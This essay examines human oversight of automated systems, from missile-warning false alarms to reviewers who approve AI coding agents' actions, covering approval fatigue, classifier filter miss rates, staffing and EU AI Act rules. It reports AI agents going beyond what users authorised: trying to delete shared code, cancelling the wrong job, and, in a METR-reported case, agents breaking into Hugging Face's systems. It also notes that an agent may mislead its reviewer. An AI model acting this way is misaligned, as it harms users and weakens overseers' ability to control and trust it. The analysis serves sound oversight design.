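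CNN couldn't establish what the cargo really was or, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A Pentagon official quoted in Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) declined to discuss the incident but said the department was committed to rigorous verification. The many other articles all depend on CNN's anonymous sources, so they add no confirmation. In CNN's account, as Report gives it, a single source said that the document was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the remarks to two people and so seems to add a witness.

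In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) says the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though nobody has published what the analyst checked. It doesn't fit the officers who planned the boarding, because they apparently didn't know AI had been involved. They trusted a familiar kind of document, whose format implied that a person had weighed the evidence. Training them to be sceptical of AI could have helped only if the report had been labelled as AI-assisted, or had shown which statements came from the ship's papers and which from the chatbot.

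Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor officers have always failed to question their data, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. According to the Indian Express, one of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and some officials said AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to work faster.

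People can also blame AI too quickly. On 28 February an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Agahi uses the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error, and Keating attributes the strike to data that was probably out of date. A person with an old target list could have made the same mistake, though without AI there might not have been a thousand targets in a day.

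### Filtering false warnings

AI's most promising task in missile warning is probably sorting sensor data. Software can compare a heat source with the infrared signatures of thousands of past launches and look for readings that suggest a faulty sensor. It doesn't get bored during a quiet night or expect the next event to be harmless because the last hundred were. If it removed most false warnings, the remaining warnings would be more credible.

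Crews would also lose practice, the problem Bainbridge described. American officers discussed 147 possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. A filter that removed nine in ten would have left about 15, or one every five weeks. Simulated warnings would have to replace the lost practice.

The lack of data from a real attack is a harder problem. Engineers would have to train the software on test launches, space launches and simulations. It could make very few errors on those and still fail if an enemy launched from an unexpected place or disguised the missiles. Such an attack would surprise people too, but an officer can notice that a situation is strange and ask a colleague, while a classifier may assign high confidence to its answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

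Combining the sensor data in one program would also remove some of the protection that comes from having several sensors. If the same software interprets satellite and radar data, one flaw can make both show a false attack or miss a real one. Separate programs with different designers and training data would preserve more of that protection but cost more.

Faster analysis could give leaders more or less time to decide. If software cut the assessment from three minutes to 30 seconds, the president would gain two and a half minutes to think or wait for radar confirmation. But planners might instead shorten the timetable and expect an answer sooner, especially if they believed an adversary's machines were faster still. The outcome depends on the procedure, so commanders should decide in advance to use any time saved for checking.

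The Swedish screening trial is a safer model than a filter that deletes suspected false tracks. Software could rank events and send the doubtful ones to more people. Officers would keep access to the direct sensor readings and regularly examine a sample of the events ranked as harmless. They would also record their own judgement before seeing the software's score. This takes perhaps 20 or 30 seconds longer than reading a number off a screen, and a crew with ten minutes usually has time for it.

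## Design an oversight role for an AI system

A person in an oversight role must notice when an automated system is going wrong and be able to stop or correct it. NORAD's duty officers had this role in 1980, when they checked their computers' warnings against the sensors. Programmers have it today when they approve the commands of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as editing files or running programs. Most of the evidence on people who oversee agents comes from programming, where agents are most common.

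At a hypothetical company, coding agents ask for permission to act 2,000 times a day, and two of those actions would do serious harm if someone approved them.

### Name the failures to catch

Reviewers who are told only to stop anything risky have to make up their own standard. A list of actions to stop, based on real incidents, is a better one. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes several incidents from its own staff in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies of the code on a shared server. Another asked an agent to cancel a job, and it chose the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In both cases the agent was pursuing the user's goal but went beyond what the user had authorised. A useful list would therefore include deleting things that nobody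 can restore, sending private data outside the company, skipping a safety check, and using a password meant for another task.

Writing the list takes time because people disagree about what belongs on it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had AI models play three reviewers and judge 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. This doesn't measure human disagreement, but a company could repeat the exercise with its own staff in an afternoon. The list has failed if two reviewers using it still give different answers to the same request, or if an incident occurs that matches nothing on it.

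### Check what the overseer can see, and when

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites earlier work that sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Rest helps with self-control but not with missing information.

Approval requests often leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

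A better display may not be enough for good oversight. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent gives its user, so that it set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily fail to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but the misplaced confidence is a reason to test any new display before relying on it.

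*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same confidence among 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28% of such tasks in the first round and in 51% in the second, after they saw their first results. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking would have found more defects.

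Many professionals also rely on automatic checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

The designer should show the reviewer the user's original instruction, the likely effect of the action, and some evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The system should also hold any irreversible action until someone has decided whether to allow it. Watching the agent live is a poor substitute. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions.

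Holding actions for approval causes delay. An agent that waits ten minutes for each of 20 approvals loses more than three hours. This step has failed if reviewers regularly decide faster than they could have read the request.

### Count the decisions

Reviewing 2,000 requests at one minute each takes 33 hours. If two requests a day are harmful, reviewers who detect 80% of them miss 0.4 a day, or 146 a year. If fatigue lowers detection to 60%, they miss 292 a year, even though a person still approves every action.

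A large group of agents can produce far more material than this. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged in roughly five days. Reading them as they appeared, at one minute each, would have taken about 47 people reading five hours a day. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to delegate much of its own analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The count indicates only the scale of the problem, because the messages were not requests for approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly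 fails.

The usual remedy is a filter, a program that sends only suspicious requests to people. The number of harmful requests missed per day is then

$$\text{misses} = 2\,(1 - f\,d)$$

where f is the share of harmful requests that the filter passes to a reviewer and d is the share of those that the reviewer detects. In the table, the filter sends 200 requests a day to people.

| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Harmful requests missed a day |
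|---|---|---|
| Review everything, detect 80% | 33 | 0.40 |
| Review everything, detect 60% | 33 | 0.80 |
| Filter passes on 90%; one minute each, detect 80% | 3.3 | 0.56 |
| Filter passes on 90%; five minutes each, detect 95% | 17 | 0.29 |
| Filter passes on 70%; five minutes each, detect 95% | 17 | 0.67 |

A filter helps most if the company uses some of the time saved to read the remaining requests more carefully. Even if reviewers then detect 95% of the harmful requests that reach them, the filter must pass on more than 84% of all harmful requests for them to catch more than fresh reviewers who read everything.

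Anthropic has published figures for its own two-stage filter. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second stage added, the filter blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones. If those rates held at the invented company, the first stage alone would send reviewers about 170 requests a day and miss one harmful request a week. Both stages together would send them about ten a day and miss more than two harmful requests a week. Anthropic had good reason to add the second stage because it wanted to interrupt users as little as possible, but a company with reviewers on duty should prefer the first stage alone. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

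Harmful requests that the filter misses are very hard to find. In the 90% case, 1,800 requests go unread each day, including one harmful request every five days. Someone who read 50 of these at random each day would find a harmful one about every six months. The company will learn more by testing the filter on known harmful examples.

A growing queue is a clear sign that the count was wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses what should happen when effective oversight isn't feasible. The company could limit the agents' access, for example by keeping them out of the live customer database, so that fewer requests can do serious harm.

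### Set staffing, shifts and breaks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on how reviewers tire. The company paid 1,053 testers, who knew that it was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The article doesn't report whether the position of the dangerous command was random, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

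Turan simulated the effects of such a decline. The reviewer in the simulation is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When a filter sent this reviewer 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones did. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that asking people to review more could make a system less safe.

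The company might have people review for half an hour at a time, with different work in between, for five hours of an eight-hour shift. No experiment has established the best session length for this job, but half an hour keeps each session below 50 requests. Thirty-three hours of review a day then requires seven shifts. If each person works 220 days a year, the company needs 12 people. It should also limit their weekly hours, as employers of reactor operators must.

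With the filter and one minute per request, a single shift could do all the reading. But covering the whole day still takes three shifts, or five employees, and the person on duty at 4 a.m. would see a request about every seven minutes. Unlike missile crews, the company can let most requests wait until morning. The agents lose a night's work, but this removes the shift on which people perform worst. Results from known test requests, sorted by hour and by time since the last break, will show whether the schedule is failing.

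### Limit alarms and approval requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they accumulate. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's first account and 97% in the later one. The approval rate alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. At the invented company, for example, only two requests in 2,000 are harmful, so an ideal reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, but they may have disliked the approach without seeing any danger in it.

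Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. Over roughly the same months, approval of code written by humans in those projects fell, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would also have given reviewers less to comment on.

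There is stronger evidence that people avoid approval requests altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports about mishandled files, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something.

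In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the company's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people with something to lose might do better. Among sessions its safety system had already flagged, the company also found serious, unrequested harm in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those checked automatically. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands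 through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

It is sensible for people to approve plans and irreversible actions, and for software to check routine commands. Requests that reach people need to be ranked by priority. Heinrich and colleagues cite industrial guidance that only 5% of alarms should have high priority and 15% medium. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at a Texaco refinery in Wales in 1994, 275 alarms were active and 87% of them had high priority. By the 5% guideline, about ten of 200 filtered requests should be marked urgent. When people are asked less often, a harmful command may pass because it looks routine. If people start choosing "always allow", they are still getting too many requests.

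### Give authority to stop without penalty

Reviewers who are careful enough to be useful will often stop harmless work. Suppose the company's reviewers detect 80% of harmful requests and wrongly reject 2% of harmless ones. They will stop about 42 requests a day, of which fewer than two are harmful. A manager who judged them by how many of the requests they stopped were harmful would give them a success rate of 4%, and might tell them to be less cautious.

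The company should therefore let a reviewer stop an agent without asking permission and without having to prove afterwards that the danger was real. It can likewise protect people who report requests they missed. Wrong rejections will waste some of the agents' time. At ten minutes each, 40 a day add up to almost seven hours.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from having its output approved. A programmer with a deadline does benefit when she reviews her own agent, but she also knows best what she asked for. The company could let her approve ordinary actions and have someone outside her team review irreversible ones. A fall in rejections shortly before deadlines would show that reviewers don't feel free to stop work.

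Some users prefer to step in only when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, covering the same Anthropic study, calls the increase in interruptions small. Interrupting can stop mistakes that build up gradually, but it comes too late to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

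### Keep skills in practice

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company should therefore choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their familiarity with the tool.

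That knowledge may fade if reviewers only approve what agents produce. One person interviewed for the same study said that her coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. The company could have each reviewer spend one day in five working without AI. This would raise the staff needed for full review from 12 to 15, so it would be easy to cut from a budget. Falling scores on unassisted tasks would warn that reviewers were losing their knowledge, so the company should start recording those scores before it introduces the agents.

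### Test the role in service

Test requests, like the fake bombs that airports insert into X-ray images, show how many harmful requests people catch. Ten a day would give the company 300 results a month, enough to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. Some should enter before the filter and others should go straight to the reviewers, because a combined score wouldn't show whether the filter or the reviewers were failing. As in Anthropic's experiment, the test requests should only look dangerous, so that approving one does nothing.

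The tests take up review time and make harmful requests six times as common. The higher frequency probably helps reviewers stay watchful, but the measured detection rate applies only while the tests continue. A single bad result or a warning to be more careful may not have a lasting effect. Participants in Dissanayake's study caught half of the hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are very small, but they are a reason not to rely on one training session a year.

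Yu and colleagues suggest taking a second look when one reviewer approves many submissions in a row. That makes sense where reviewers approve about a third of submissions. But at the invented company, 100 requests in a row will all be harmless about 90% of the time, so one can learn almost nothing about a reviewer from a long run of approvals.

Managers should set the lowest acceptable detection rate before they see any test results, and decide what they will do if reviewers fall below it. They might suspend the agents' access to important systems until detection recovers. The tests have failed as a safeguard if reviewers fall below that rate and the agents carry on as before.

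### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), their designers must enable people to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

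These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover missile warning. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk unless it serves one of the listed uses.

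Article 14 doesn't set a maximum number of requests per person, a limit on hours or a minimum detection rate. A company that gave one reviewer 2,000 requests a day wouldn't break any numerical rule, though a regulator could argue that its oversight was ineffective. The article is more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which should keep the second check independent of the first.

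*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions that an employer can answer, such as when staff should not use the system at all and whether the system suspends itself when uncertainty passes a set limit. These questions are more useful than a general instruction to remain aware of automation bias, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

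### The argument that human oversight is false comfort

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so requiring a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency that bought it avoid responsibility.

Part of his evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). They gave people files on criminal defendants, with or without a computer's risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the computer alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the computer's. This false sense of security can be deadly in war. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber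 stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

The person in the role may also be blamed when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the invented company dismissed a reviewer for missing one harmful request among hundreds that day, it would be blaming her for a failure caused by the way it designed her job.

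One reply is that newer law requires more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires effective oversight, but also that there is no agreed measure of "effective", so the strength of this reply depends on the tests that regulators accept.

A stronger reply is that people sometimes have information the machine lacks. When Anthropic examined the harmful actions its filter had missed, it found that the filter had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. The user could easily have corrected that error if a request for approval had made clear what was about to happen. This supports asking people about a few decisions that depend on their intentions, but not asking them to inspect every command, which Anthropic's experiment suggests they do badly.

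Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight, and then to get public approval. His criticism is persuasive against a rule that only requires a person to be involved. It is weaker when an organisation measures the overseer's detection rate and commits to restricting the system if that rate falls, but few organisations have published such figures.

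### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Reviewers of AI agents have far more cases to assess than nuclear officers do. In two hours, the invented company's agents make more requests than the number of times American officers discussed possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. A missile officer's main difficulty is staying ready when almost nothing happens, while a reviewer has to keep thinking about requests that nearly all look the same. If a filter works so well that people rarely see a request, staying ready can become the reviewer's main difficulty too.

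People overseeing AI agents can also have less time to respond than missile-warning officers, who have a few minutes to compare sensors. An agent can delete a database before a person has finished reading the command. Oversight of agents therefore has to rely more on approval in advance, limited access and backups than on a quick human response.

Rockets also change slowly, and their heat looks much the same from year to year, but an AI company can replace a model in a day, and the new one may make different mistakes. The reviewer's job can also change, as it did in August 2026 when Anthropic made automatic checking the default for many customers. A detection rate measured before such a change may not hold afterwards, so the company has to repeat its tests.

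An AI system may also mislead its overseer. An enemy could try to deceive missile-warning officers too, but the officers rely on their own side's satellites and radars, while a reviewer often depends on the agent's own explanation of what it is doing. Anthropic withholds those explanations from its filter so that persuasive reasoning can't influence the decision. Human reviewers could likewise look at the action and the user's instruction before reading the agent's reasons.

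Nuclear work has a long history and formal entry requirements. Missile officers need certification, and American reactor operators need a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No comparable licence exists for people who oversee AI agents, and companies have used such agents widely for only a few years. Rules about rest and breaks should still transfer fairly well, because reviewers need sleep as much as missile officers do. Designers should not copy error rates and staffing ratios from nuclear work without new tests.

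The comparison with nuclear command also understates one advantage of overseeing AI agents. Unlike missile attacks, the agents' mistakes happen regularly, so a company that records them can discover within months which ones its reviewers miss.
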